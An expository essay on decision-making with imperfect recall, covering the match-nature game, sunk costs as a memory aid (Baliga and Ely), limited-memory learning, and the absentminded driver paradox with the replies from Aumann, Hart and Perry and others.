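Halpern and Pass use their distinction between committing to a strategy and reconsidering it to define two versions of sequential equilibrium, the stricter test that also covers information sets the plan would not reach. In the ex ante version, the agent commits in advance and considers only strategies that prescribe the same action throughout an information set. In the interim version, the agent may switch strategies along the way, even if it then acts differently in situations that it cannot tell apart in the original game.

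The ex ante version needs a rule for which choices an agent may change when it considers switching at some information set. Halpern and Pass allow changes at that set and at any later set that the agent can reach only through it. The agent can reach the guess through right as well as left, so an agent that has seen left may reconsider whether to stop but not what to guess.

Both the best plan and the second-best plan pass this check. This is undesirable because an equilibrium for a single agent should at least be an optimal plan.

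With perfect recall, it is enough to check one deviation at a time. If the agent cannot gain by changing a single action at a single information set, it cannot gain by changing several together. The runner-up plan shows why this fails here. It is worth 2.5, and to turn it into the best plan, worth 3, the agent has to change all three instructions:

- Changing only what it does after left lowers the value to 2.
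- Changing only what it does after right lowers it to 0.5.
- Changing only the guess lowers it to −2.
- Changing any two of the three gives 2, 0 or −1, depending on the pair.

An agent that looks for one improvement at a time will therefore never find the better plan. Halpern and Pass solve this by letting the agent change its plan at several information sets together. Every route to the guess passes through either "saw left" or "saw right", so the guess comes after the two taken as a pair. An agent that considers both together can replace the runner-up with the best plan, and only the best plan passes this stronger check. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and that their definition agrees with the standard one under perfect recall.

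But the agent never reaches both information sets in a single play of the game. Comparing what it would gain after right with what it would lose after left makes sense only for a planner who does not yet know what chance will do. The ex ante version therefore supports the original plan partly because it assumes the planner's point of view from the start. It cannot by itself persuade an agent that has seen left to care about what would have happened after right.

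Halpern and Pass show that, under natural assumptions about the costs of memory, the ex ante and interim versions coincide again when the agent's own design determines what it forgets. In their computational games, each agent chooses a program to play for it, and the program's internal state is the agent's memory. Memory may be costly, so an agent can rationally choose to forget. The result is easiest to see if switching programs partway through adds no cost. Running one program and then switching to another is equivalent to running a third, which the agent could have chosen at the start. Any improvement it could make partway through was therefore already available when it planned.

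### Which past self does the plan belong to?

Suppose the agent's earlier self, the planner, chose R before chance moved, and a later self, the reviser, chose L after seeing chance move left. When the agent comes to guess, it remembers both instructions and which self gave each, but not which way chance went. It should guess L, because the reviser had the same goal as the planner and knew everything the planner knew, plus which way chance went. Following the original plan would yield −6 instead of 3.

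The most recent decision does not always deserve the most weight. Suppose Maria had forgotten the small print by November and changed her mind that month after glancing at a brochure. Her November decision would be closer to the moment of action than her March one, but she would have known less when she made it. In the match-nature game, the reviser also decides later, but it deserves more trust because it knew more.

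The planner and the reviser seem to disagree about what to do after left only because the description of the problem leaves out what the agent will remember. If the planner were sure that a revision would survive, it would want the agent to revise, because that would raise the average from 3 to 3.5. If the planner knew that the revision would be lost, it would want the agent to stop, and so would the reviser once it worked out that its later self would guess R.

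The dispute therefore depends on whether the agent will remember its intention after forgetting the facts behind it. Often it may, but this is not certain. Suppose the agent will remember its new intention with probability q and will otherwise fall back on the original plan and guess R. Continuing after left is then worth 3q − 6(1 − q) = 9q − 6, which is more than the 2 it gets from stopping only if q is greater than 8/9. An agent that expects to remember its change of plan four times out of five should still stop, even though it knows that L is the right guess.

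## After forgetting, what does a past plan or decision tell the agent?

When the agent in the match-nature game guesses, it no longer knows the chance outcome. It may still remember its plan, or what it did a moment ago, or only the rules of the game. Any of these can be evidence about what it has forgotten. Outside the game, people often remember what they decided but not why, as Maria does with her pension.

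### When the agent remembers its plan

An agent that remembers the best plan (stop after left, continue after right, guess R) infers that chance went right, so it guesses R. It can both follow its plan and act on its present beliefs, because those beliefs come from the plan. An agent that ignored its plan and treated left and right as equally likely would value L at 0.5 and R at −1. It would guess L and receive −2.

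Piccione and Rubinstein give a general rule for such inferences. The agent's degree of belief in each situation in an information set should equal the probability of reaching that situation under the plan, divided by the sum of these probabilities for the whole set. Under the best plan, the agent reaches the guess after left with probability 0 and after right with probability 1/2, so it should be certain that chance went right. If it had planned to continue in both cases, each probability would be 1/2, and the agent would learn nothing about which way chance went from reaching the guess.

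The agent can be certain that chance went right only if it always carries out its plan. Suppose that after left it continues by mistake with probability ε. It then reaches the guess after right with probability 1/2 and after left with probability ε/2, so the probability that chance went right is 1/(1 + ε). With the payoffs of this game, R is the better guess when this probability is above 0.6, or equivalently when ε is below 2/3. Even an agent that fails to stop after left half the time should therefore guess R. Battigalli assumes that an agent that notices no departure from its plan believes there was none, but a much weaker belief is enough to justify guessing R here.

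### When the agent forgets the plan as well

The match-nature game has only one best plan, so an agent that has forgotten its plan can work it out again, as long as it trusts that it planned well.

With perfect recall, an agent does not need to know which plan it chose. As Halpern and Pass point out, it can compute the best move whenever it has to act, and if several moves tie, any of them will do. But ties matter when the agent forgets. Their symmetric version of the game has two best plans, one to guess L and one to guess R. A correct guess is worth 3 but a random guess is worth −1.5 on average, so a prudent agent might stop and take 2.

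How prudent the agent should be depends on how likely it is to remember the plan. If it will remember with probability m and otherwise guess at random, continuing is worth 3m − 1.5(1 − m) = 4.5m − 1.5. This is more than 2 only if m is greater than 7/9, or about 78%.

The agent could also average 2.5 without remembering anything about its planning if it had a fixed way of breaking ties, such as preferring the plan whose guess comes first in the alphabet. It would choose the L plan before the game, and when it came to guess, it would use the same rule to work out that it had chosen the L plan. This works only if the same rule occurs to it both times.

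Battigalli discusses an example in which the agent can take a safe payoff at the start or try for a higher one that either of two plans would secure. If the agent remembers its plan, taking the safe payoff looks like a mistake. If it does not remember, he thinks theorists should not rule out the safe choice.

### When the agent forgets its own act

The man who hid his key under one of two flowerpots has forgotten which pot he chose, which is something he did rather than something he saw. Finding the key is worth 2 if it is under the dry left pot and 1 if it is under the damp right one. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3 has the same structure, in which the agent moves twice and forgets its first move before making the second.

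Suppose the man has always used the right pot. He has good reason to look there because that is where he hides the key, and good reason to hide it there because that is where he will look. He finds the key every time, so experience gives him no reason to doubt the habit, although switching pots at both steps would be worth twice as much. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that treating the agent as a series of separate selves does not rule out this inferior pair of choices.

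A man with no such habit can reason as the agent in the match-nature game did. The left pot is better, so he probably used it. He does not need to be very sure, because looking on the left is better whenever the probability that he hid the key there is above 1/3. But if he has always used the right pot, this reasoning will mislead him. He should give more weight to what he knows about how he actually behaves than to a calculation of how he ought to have behaved.

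Breaking the habit by hiding the key on the left helps him only if he later remembers the change. If he remembers with probability q and otherwise looks on the right as usual, he can expect 2q. That is more than the 1 he gets from his habit only if q is above 1/2.

Computer programs that search for good plans can also end up with an inferior one. Because the best plan is hard to find in general, Tewolde and colleagues looked for plans that the agent cannot improve by changing its action on a single occasion. They compared search methods on 61 problems. One family of methods, called regret matching, gives more weight to actions that would have done better so far. Its plans were at least as good as those from gradient descent, the standard method, and often better.

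### What a decision is worth without its reasons

Maria's case needs a different calculation, because her decision is evidence about the world and she now has new evidence against it. Suppose one of the two pension funds is better and, before she read anything, each was equally likely to be that one. Research as careful as hers in March identifies the better fund 80% of the time, and she chose the older fund because her research favoured it. The two brochures she has in December favour the newer fund, and brochures like these favour the better fund 70% of the time. Suppose also that errors in the research are independent of errors in the brochures.

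If the older fund is better, her research was right and the brochures are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the newer fund is better, her research was wrong and the brochures are right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that the older fund is better is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. She should keep to her decision even though everything she can now read favours the other fund. (This treats the decision purely as evidence. Whether it also has an authority that goes beyond evidence is a separate question.)

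The result can be different if the funds may have changed since March. Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that the fund that was better then is worse now. Before Maria looks at the brochures, the probability that the older fund is better now is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The brochures lower it to (0.62 × 0.3)/(0.62 × 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.7), or about 41%, so she should switch. The same is true whenever the probability of such a reversal is above 1/6.

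It matters what "a 30% chance of change" means. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from one another's choices, a change means that the better option is redrawn at random, so half the time it stays the same. A 30% chance of that kind of change is only a 15% chance that the funds have swapped places. The older fund is then better with a probability of about 51%, so Maria should keep to her decision, but only by a narrow margin.

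She also has to ask whether the brochures are new evidence. If she read them in March, she already took them into account when she chose the older fund, and she would be counting them twice if she held them against that fund now.

### Inertia and impulsiveness

Maria loses nothing by forgetting the small print in this example. Her decision shows which fund the small print favoured, and she remembers how careful she was, so she reaches the same conclusion as someone who remembers every line. Forgetting makes a difference when people also forget how strong their reasons were.

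Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, study a person or firm that remembers its previous actions but not the reasons for them. In a stable environment, this memory loss makes it more likely to continue its old policy than it would be with full recall, which they call inertia. In a volatile environment, memory loss can make it less likely to do so, which they call impulsiveness.

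An example shows how forgetting can have both effects. Suppose someone chose between two options after either careful research, which is right 90% of the time, or a quick look, which is right 60% of the time. The two methods were equally likely, and the person no longer remembers which one they used. New evidence then arrives that is right 70% of the time. A sensible person follows the old choice or the new evidence, whichever is more reliable.

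| | Nothing has changed | 20% chance that the options have swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Old choice is right, after careful research | 90% | 74% |
| Old choice is right, after a quick look | 60% | 56% |
| Old choice is right, if the person forgets which it was | 75% | 65% |
| Person with full recall keeps to the old choice | 77% of the time | 76% of the time |
| Forgetful person keeps to the old choice | 100% of the time | 56% of the time |

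In both columns, a person with full recall trusts careful research over the new evidence and the new evidence over a quick look. The forgetful person has to treat every past choice as average in quality. If nothing has changed, the average of 75% beats the new evidence, so the forgetful person never switches, even when the old choice came from a quick look. If the options may have swapped places, the average falls to 65%, and the forgetful person always follows the new evidence, even when careful research supported the old choice.

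Memory loss does not always cause impulsiveness in a volatile environment. If the chance of a swap is above 25%, even careful research is less reliable than the new evidence, so the person should follow the new evidence whether or not their memory is good.

The inertia and the impulsiveness are excessive only by comparison with full recall. In the stable case, the forgetful person is right 75% of the time and someone with full recall 80%, but the forgetful person would be right only 70% of the time if they always followed the new evidence. Someone with a poor memory who seems stubborn may be making good use of the information they have. Hirshleifer and Welch conclude that organisational routines should matter more in stable environments than in volatile ones.

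Repeating a decision many times does not necessarily make it better evidence. In the basic model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, people choose one after another. Each person has one private signal and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. The successive selves of a person who remembers only past actions are in much the same position. If the first two choices agree, the third person does best to copy them whatever their own signal is, and so does everyone after that, so their choices reveal nothing new. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the choice that everyone ends up making is right only about 75% of the time, whereas someone who could see all the signals would eventually be almost certain which choice is right.

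A man who has taken the same route to work for ten years may therefore have evidence for it from only two mornings. Each person in the model ignores how their choice affects those who come later. But a forgetful individual shares the goals of his later selves, so he has a reason to act on a new signal now and then, to give them something to learn from.

### Sunk costs as a memory aid

People often continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy, because what they have spent is gone whatever they do next. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, argue that continuing for this reason can be a reasonable way to make up for a poor memory. A doctoral student may not remember why she started, but she knows that she has put in five years.

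In their model, an investor learns the expected value X of a project and the cost c₁ of starting it. If he starts, he later learns the cost c₂ of completing it. He gets X − c₁ − c₂ if he completes the project and −c₁ if he abandons it. An investor who remembers X completes the project whenever c₂ is no more than X, regardless of c₁.

Suppose the investor remembers c₁ but forgets X. He should complete the project if c₂ is no more than the average value of the projects he would have started at cost c₁. Let c̄ be the most he will pay to complete a project. A project is worth starting if the probability that c₂ is at most c̄, multiplied by the average gain from completing it in those cases, is at least c₁. When c₁ is high, only valuable projects meet this condition, so remembering a high starting cost gives him evidence that the project is valuable.

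Which projects he should start and how much he should be willing to pay later depend on each other. Baliga and Ely prove that if X and c₁ are independent, the best plan makes him more willing to complete a project the more he has already spent on it. They call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even though they knew it would be unprofitable.

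Sunk costs can also be a reason to stop. If wells are expensive to dig at some site, extracting the oil may be expensive too, so a high starting cost suggests a lower long-run profit. Baliga and Ely call the resulting reluctance to continue the pro-rata effect. In one of their numerical examples, this effect is stronger than the Concorde effect when starting costs are low and weaker when they are high.

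They tested a simple version in which X is 7 or 12, c₁ is 1 or 6, and c₂ is 1 or 10, all independent and with equal probabilities. The investor should start every project except those worth 7 that cost 6 to start, because even with the cheapest completion their total payoff would be 0. An investor who remembers paying 6 can infer that the project is worth 12, and should complete it even if that costs 10. One who remembers paying 1 would have started either kind of project, so he should value his at 9.5, the average of 7 and 12, and refuse to pay 10.

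Baliga and Ely say that their best plan is time-consistent, because the investor cannot gain by changing only his decision to start the project or only his decision to complete it. But the plan fails the stricter test that Piccione and Rubinstein used for the match-nature game. Suppose the investor sees a project worth 12 that costs 1 to start. Under the plan, he will complete it only if that costs 1, for an average payoff of 4.5. Completing it in either case would be worth 5.5, so he would like to plan on that, but he can't because by then he won't be able to tell this project from one worth 7. The same conflict arises in the match-nature game. Here it disappears once the investor has forgotten the project's value.

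### What people did in the experiment

The participants were 100 business students at Northwestern University. After ten practice rounds, each played 20 rounds. At the start of a round, the computer showed two numbers, each 7 or 12, and highlighted one as the project's value. Participants made all their decisions about starting projects before any about completing them. When they returned to a project, they saw both numbers and the starting cost again, but not which number had been highlighted, so they had to rely on memory or inference unless the two numbers were the same. The experimenters paid 20 randomly chosen participants between $78 and $119, depending on their results.

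The interesting decisions are those where completing the project cost 10. The table shows how often participants completed it.

| | After paying 1 to start | After paying 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers were 12 | 118 of 131 (90%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| The numbers were 7 and 12 | 71 of 210 (34%) | 40 of 94 (43%) |

When participants knew the project was worth 12, they should always have completed it, but they were much less likely to do so after paying 6 than after paying 1. This is the reverse of the usual sunk cost fallacy, and the theory does not predict it for people who know the value. When participants had to rely on memory, they were somewhat more likely to complete the project after paying 6, as the theory predicts.

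The increase from 34% to 43% is not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.18). Baliga and Ely's main estimate adds this 9-point increase to the 33-point fall among participants who knew the value. The total effect is 41 points after rounding and is highly significant. But the estimate assumes that a high cost made participants who had forgotten the value just as reluctant to continue as those who knew it, and the experiment cannot confirm that.

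Baliga and Ely also separately analyzed the participants who had always completed projects that they knew were worth 12. When these participants did not know the value, they completed 32% of projects after paying 1 and 50% after paying 6 (p = 0.059). This comparison supports the theory without needing the assumption, but it covers only 122 decisions.

Even so, participants used the inference much less than they could have. Anyone who had started projects sensibly could be sure that a project with a starting cost of 6 was worth 12, yet participants completed fewer than half of those projects when completing them cost 10.

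Baliga and Ely suggest that people use rules of thumb about past costs that suit most situations, but sometimes apply them where they do not fit. That could explain why the participants responded to sunk costs even when they knew the value. However, this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because a rule of thumb could push behaviour in either direction.

Other experiments also give mixed results. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave participants a two-stage investment task and found that larger initial investments made them less likely to continue. The same study found the usual sunk cost fallacy in answers to hypothetical questions. Negrini and colleagues think aversion to risk and losses could explain the reversal, with no role for memory. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, let people who had worked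 to earn a lottery exchange it for one that was plainly better, and 23% kept the worse one, a choice that forgotten reasons could hardly justify.

In the best-known field study of sunk costs, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold theatre season tickets at randomly chosen prices. They reported in 1985 that people who had paid full price attended more often. Baliga and Ely's 2009 draft of *Mnemonomics* offers another explanation. Early buyers who got a discount may have told friends who were less keen on theatre, and those friends then came hoping for a discount too. The discounted group would then attend less often even if nobody cared about sunk costs.

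### Agents that learn nothing from their own past choices

The agents in these models ask why they acted as they did, but the agent in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) does not. It faces the same choice repeatedly, and each time it recalls a random sample of its past actions and their outcomes. Once its history is long enough, it recalls k experiences on average, no matter how much longer the history becomes. It treats these as its only experiences and chooses the action that seems best based on them.

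Suppose a café serves a good lunch on 70% of days, and that going there is worthwhile if the lunch is good at least half the time. A customer starts with no opinion of the café. Each day he recalls five past lunches on average, some at the café and some elsewhere, and he goes to the café unless he recalls more bad lunches there than good ones. In the long run, he goes on about 87% of days and stays away on the rest because he happens to recall mostly bad lunches there.

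A pattern of choices like this one is a stochastic memory equilibrium, in which the agent's choices produce memories that lead it to keep choosing with the same frequencies. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the frequencies of an agent's choices settle down, they settle at such an equilibrium. As k grows, the agent's behaviour approaches that of an agent with perfect memory.

A customer who did draw conclusions from his own choices might return to the café even if he recalled only two lunches there, both bad. If he knew that he had been going most days for years, he could infer that his experience as a whole must have been better than those two lunches suggest. The naive customer doesn't make this inference because he believes that he remembers everything. Fudenberg and colleagues note that he could attribute any puzzling past choice to a passing change in taste.

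Their model also explains why neutral reminders of past visits lead people to go to the gym more often, and why the effect is largest for those who go least. Someone who rarely goes has few visits to recall, so an extra memory makes more difference.

Real people probably fall somewhere in between. The students in Baliga and Ely's experiment seem to have drawn some conclusions from their past costs, but far fewer than they could have. People may also fail to notice that they have forgotten their reasons. The Psychologist describes a study that asked people twice, some time apart, why they had acquired a particular album. Only one in five gave consistent reasons, and the most common change was to invent new ones. Someone who does this will judge the decision by the invented reasons and may never consider how good the original ones were.

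### When a past decision is poor evidence

Inferring forgotten reasons from a past decision assumes that the earlier self was competent. Suppose Maria is not sure that she followed her research in March. With probability r she did, and otherwise she picked a fund at random. Her decision is then right with probability 0.8r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.3r, which exceeds the brochures' 70% reliability only if r is above 2/3. Similarly, the café customer's past choices are weaker evidence than they look, because he based each one on a few random memories.

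A past decision deserves weight only if the earlier self also knew something that the present self does not. If Maria glanced at an advertisement in March and has two detailed brochures now, her March decision deserves little weight, even if she responded sensibly to the advertisement. To tell whether her decision was better informed than that, she has to remember that she read the small print, but not what it said.

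Finally, the earlier and later selves must want the same thing. In March, Maria wanted a decent income in old age, and she still does, so her choice of fund is evidence about which one will provide it. If she had chosen the older fund because it avoided tobacco shares, her choice would be little evidence of which fund pays more. Someone who has forgotten her reasons may not be able to tell whether she chose for the income or for something else.

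These conditions are harder to check when someone else made the earlier decision. Lou Gerstner became head of IBM in 1993 and continued the restructuring that his much-criticised predecessor, John Akers, had begun two years earlier. Baliga and Ely interpret this as organisational forgetting, because the information behind the plan had left with Akers but the plan still reflected some of it. Gerstner, who had not been there when Akers made the plan, had to judge how well Akers had planned and how much had changed since.

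## What should a driver do who cannot tell which exit he has reached?

In December Maria at least knows that she is choosing a pension fund and has not yet moved her savings. An absentminded agent may not even know whether it has already made the choice it faces. The best-known example is the absentminded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997.

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows before he sets out that when he comes to one, he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

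The two exits belong to one information set, which the driver may pass through twice on the same trip. His plan can contain only one instruction, which he will apply at every exit he reaches.

### Without a coin

Suppose the driver must either always exit or always drive on. If he always exits, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he always drives on, he sleeps at the motel and gets 1. Neither plan gets him home, so the best he can do is drive on.

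When he comes to an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him past both on every trip. Exiting is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2 and driving on is worth 1, so he now wants to exit.

If he acts on this reasoning whenever it occurs to him, he will leave at the first exit and get 0. Piccione and Rubinstein note that his reasoning becomes circular once he takes this into account. If he would have left at the first exit, he cannot have passed it, so he must be there now and should drive on. But if he would drive on at the first exit, this may be the second, and he should leave.

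In the match-nature game, the agent saw chance's move after making its plan. Here chance makes no move, and the driver was certain all along that he would come to an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles:

- Someone who has chosen the best plan does not need to check it again when carrying it out, unless his information or his preferences have changed.
- At every moment, a person should maximise his expected payoff given what he believes at that moment.

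By the first principle the driver should drive on, and by the second he should exit.

### With a coin

An agent that is not absentminded never needs to randomise, but this driver does better if he does. To get home, he has to drive on at one exit and leave at the next, and he cannot do both by following a fixed rule. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25.

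He can do slightly better with a biased coin. Let x be the probability that he leaves whenever he comes to an exit. He gets home with probability (1 − x)x and reaches the motel with probability (1 − x)², so the plan is worth

4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x².

This is highest when x is 1/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. The driver could carry it out by rolling a die at each exit and leaving on a one or a two.

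In 90 trips under this plan, the driver reaches the first exit 90 times and the second 60 times. He is therefore at the first exit on 90 of the 150 occasions when he has to choose, so when he comes to an exit, he believes with probability 3/5 that it is the first.

Suppose he can pick a new probability of exiting, y, and use it from here on. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 1 + 2y − 3y², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y. Given his beliefs, the expected payoff is

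3/5 × (1 + 2y − 3y²) + 2/5 × (1 + 3y) = 1 + 2.4y − 1.8y².

If the driver keeps y, his probability of exiting, at 1/3, his expected payoff is 1.6. Raising y to 2/3 increases it to 1.8, the most he can get, so the conflict between his plan and his present beliefs remains even when he can randomise. But a driver who used 2/3 at every exit would average only 1 per trip, no more than he could get by always driving on.

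The same calculation works for any plan. If the driver exits with probability x, he reaches the second exit on a fraction 1 − x of his trips, so he is at the first exit with probability 1/(2 − x). Given this belief, he would prefer to exit with probability (5 − 3x)/6.

| Planned probability of exiting | Value per trip | Probability that he is at the first exit | Probability of exiting he would prefer |
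|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1/3 | **4/3** | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| 5/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 5/9 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The only plan he would not want to change, and so the only time-consistent one, is to exit with probability 5/9. It is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan. The match-nature game, by contrast, has no time-consistent plan.

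### Why switching looks better than it is

Over the 90 trips, the apparent gain comes from visits to the second exit. If the driver switches from 1/3 to 2/3 at the first exit, the value of the rest of his trip falls from 4/3 to 1, a loss of 30 over 90 visits. If he switches at the second exit, that value rises from 2 to 3, a gain of 60 over 60 visits. The net gain is 30 over 150 visits, or 0.2 per visit, which raises the average from 1.6 to 1.8.

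But he reaches the second exit 60 times only because he follows the old plan at the first. If he switched there too, he would reach the second exit only 30 times. Switching lowers his payoff by 1/3 at the first exit and raises it by 1 at the second, so he gains on average only if more than a quarter of his switches happen at the second exit, after he has driven past the first under the old plan.

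A driver who could exit with probability 1/3 at the first exit and 2/3 at the second would average 2 per trip. The driver in this problem cannot follow that plan, because he cannot tell which exit he is at. The agent in the match-nature game was similarly tempted after seeing left.

This is a good reason not to make a habit of switching. It is not a full answer to a driver who asks only about tonight and is sure that he has kept to his plan so far. Given those beliefs, the gain of 0.2 is real, provided he can keep to the new probability.

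### Does the driver learn anything at an exit?

The first principle applies only if the driver's information has not changed. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that it has. In the bar, the driver could not rule out that at an arbitrary later moment he would be on the wrong road, having left at the first exit. When he sees an exit, he can rule out that he is already on that road. On their view, he changes his mind because he has learned something, so he is not inconsistent.

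This explanation is incomplete. The driver knew in the bar that he would have this information at every exit, and he made his plan for those occasions. Ordinarily, people who plan for news they know may arrive still agree with the plan when it does. Milano and Perea accept that he should choose 1/3 if he has to fix his strategy in the bar, but they think he should choose differently if he can decide on the highway. They conclude that he cannot rationally commit in advance to either figure, since he would reject one of them now and the other later. That leaves him with two conflicting answers, each reasonable given his situation at the time.

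Aumann, Hart and Perry deny any conflict. *The Forgetful Passenger*, the shorter of their two 1997 replies, is about someone who makes no decisions about the route. A car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and the passenger cannot tell the exits apart. At the start, the probability that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is the first, so the probability rises to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This rise was certain because the car always reaches the first exit.

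Suppose someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start but an expected gain of about $3.33 at an exit. The passenger should therefore refuse it at the start and buy it at an exit, even though he knows from the start that he will want to buy it later.

The passenger's plan can allow for this. If he buys a ticket at every exit, he buys one on the trips that end at the first exit and two on the others. He loses $30 half the time and $60 a quarter of the time, and gains $140 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. So at the start he would already choose the plan "refuse now, buy at each exit". Aumann and colleagues say that what he should do at an exit differs from what he should do at the start, but not from what he should have planned to do at the exit.

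The absentminded driver's expectations change in the same way. In the bar, he values his best plan at 4/3. At an exit, he values the same plan at 1.6, because the trips that reach the second exit, which have higher payoffs, give him two occasions to ask the question. Grove and Halpern, in another of the 1997 replies, observe that he would consider an offer of 4/3 to give up the trip fair in the bar and refuse it at an exit. (The beliefs behind these figures are themselves in dispute. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox disappears under a rival rule for forming them.)

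Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion. The driver's valuation of his strategy changes, but Rabinowicz thinks this only appears to give him a reason to abandon it. As Milano and Perea explain his argument, a strategy covers both exits, and a driver who may already have passed one of them may no longer be able to carry out all of it. He therefore faces a different question on the highway from the one he answered in the bar.

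The driver may come to expect more or less from his plan partway through, but this is harmless in itself, since people often do so and still carry out their plans. The problem is that he also seems to prefer a different probability of exiting than the one he planned.

### Changing only what he does here

In their main reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the considerations at an exit differ from those in the bar, but find no inconsistency between them. As Piccione and Rubinstein report, Aumann, Hart and Perry assume that a driver at an exit can decide only what he does there, because he is not at the other exit. They also assume that he reasons the same way at both exits and knows this. They conclude that he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask only whether a different action at this one would be better.

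Suppose the driver is following the best plan. He thinks there is a 3/5 chance that he is at the first exit, and expects to leave with probability 1/3 at the other exit if he comes to it.

- If he exits, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he drives on from the first exit, he will get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. If he drives on from the second, he will get 1. So driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

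The two are equal, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan on this occasion alone, and he may as well let the die decide. The best plan is therefore modified multiself consistent, and it is the only plan for this problem that is.

The two values are equal because he chose the optimal plan. Leaving instead of driving on loses him 2 at the first exit and gains him 3 at the second. He reaches the first exit 90 times for every 60 times he reaches the second, so the total loss and the total gain are both 180. If they differed, he could have improved the plan in the bar by slightly raising or lowering his probability of exiting. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan is modified multiself consistent, including in problems with absentmindedness.

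An inferior plan can also pass on the highway, as it did for the man with the flowerpots. Suppose the first exit is worth 2, the second 0 and the motel 3. The best plan is to drive past both exits. But a driver who always leaves at the first exit can reason that if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he is better off leaving now for 2. He will never find a reason to drive to the motel if he considers changing his choice at only one exit at a time.

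According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and colleagues hold that an absentminded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out. A driver with a good plan can use Aumann and colleagues' test to confirm that he can keep to it, but the test does not help a driver with a bad plan, who has to return to the bar, at least in his imagination, and plan again.

### Is the other choice really fixed?

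Aumann and colleagues had objected that no ordinary mental process lets a driver control what he does at an exit where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein's main reply is that holding his choice at the other exit fixed is also an assumption. They ask what mental process would lead him to believe that changing his mind now is a one-off event, and no evidence of what he will do when he faces identical circumstances later.

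Milano and Perea make the same point. The driver is the same person at both exits, with the same ability to reason. If he reasons his way to a new choice at one exit, he will probably make the same choice at the other.

The assumption is more plausible for some changes of mind than for others. If the driver leaves on a sudden impulse, that tells him little about the other exit. If an argument persuades him, the same argument will be available at both exits. And it would then be misleading to suppose that he kept to the old plan at the first exit and will use the new one only from now on, as he does when he calculates that 2/3 is best. An argument that works at the second exit would have worked at the first. (Whether he should choose as though he were settling both exits at once depends on how much a choice's value as evidence should count, on which decision theorists disagree.)

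Piccione and Rubinstein think that both ways of reasoning have some appeal and that neither is valid in every case. They also mention the more radical response of giving up maximising expected payoff on present beliefs in problems like this one. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. "I am at the second exit" is not such a state, because it is true only if the driver drove past the first.

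The reply from Aumann and colleagues also depends on the driver being able to randomise. Suppose he has no coin and plans to drive on at both exits. If he holds his choice at the other exit fixed, exiting now is still worth 2 and driving on is worth 1, so his best available plan fails their test. Always exiting fails too, because a driver with that plan knows that he is at the first exit, and if he drove on just once, he would leave at the second and get home.

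Aumann and colleagues did not find the version without randomisation particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think that the paradox has its full force in that version, and that a definition of rational behaviour should not require every agent to have a randomising device. In practice, a driver without a coin could usually randomise some other way, such as by using the last digit on the number plate ahead. But an organisation that has to give all its staff the same simple instruction may not be able to randomise, and then someone who follows the instruction can correctly judge that a single exception would lead to a better result.

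### Two agents, or only the first visit

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Itzhak Gilboa blames the way Piccione and Rubinstein set up the problem, arguing that one should never put two decision points on the same path into one information set. His version has two agents with the same payoffs, and chance decides which of them acts at the first exit. Each agent acts at most once, so neither is absentminded. If each expects the other to exit with probability 1/3, both are indifferent between exiting and driving on. Exiting with probability 1/3 is the only equilibrium in which they behave alike, and it matches the driver's best plan.

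The game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. Both get 0 if the agent who exits acts first and 4 if he acts second. Each order is equally likely, so the average is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver cannot achieve this average, because he has to use the same rule at both exits. Treating him as two people adds an option that he doesn't have. They also doubt that anyone in his position would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to go first, each taking the other's behaviour as beyond his control.

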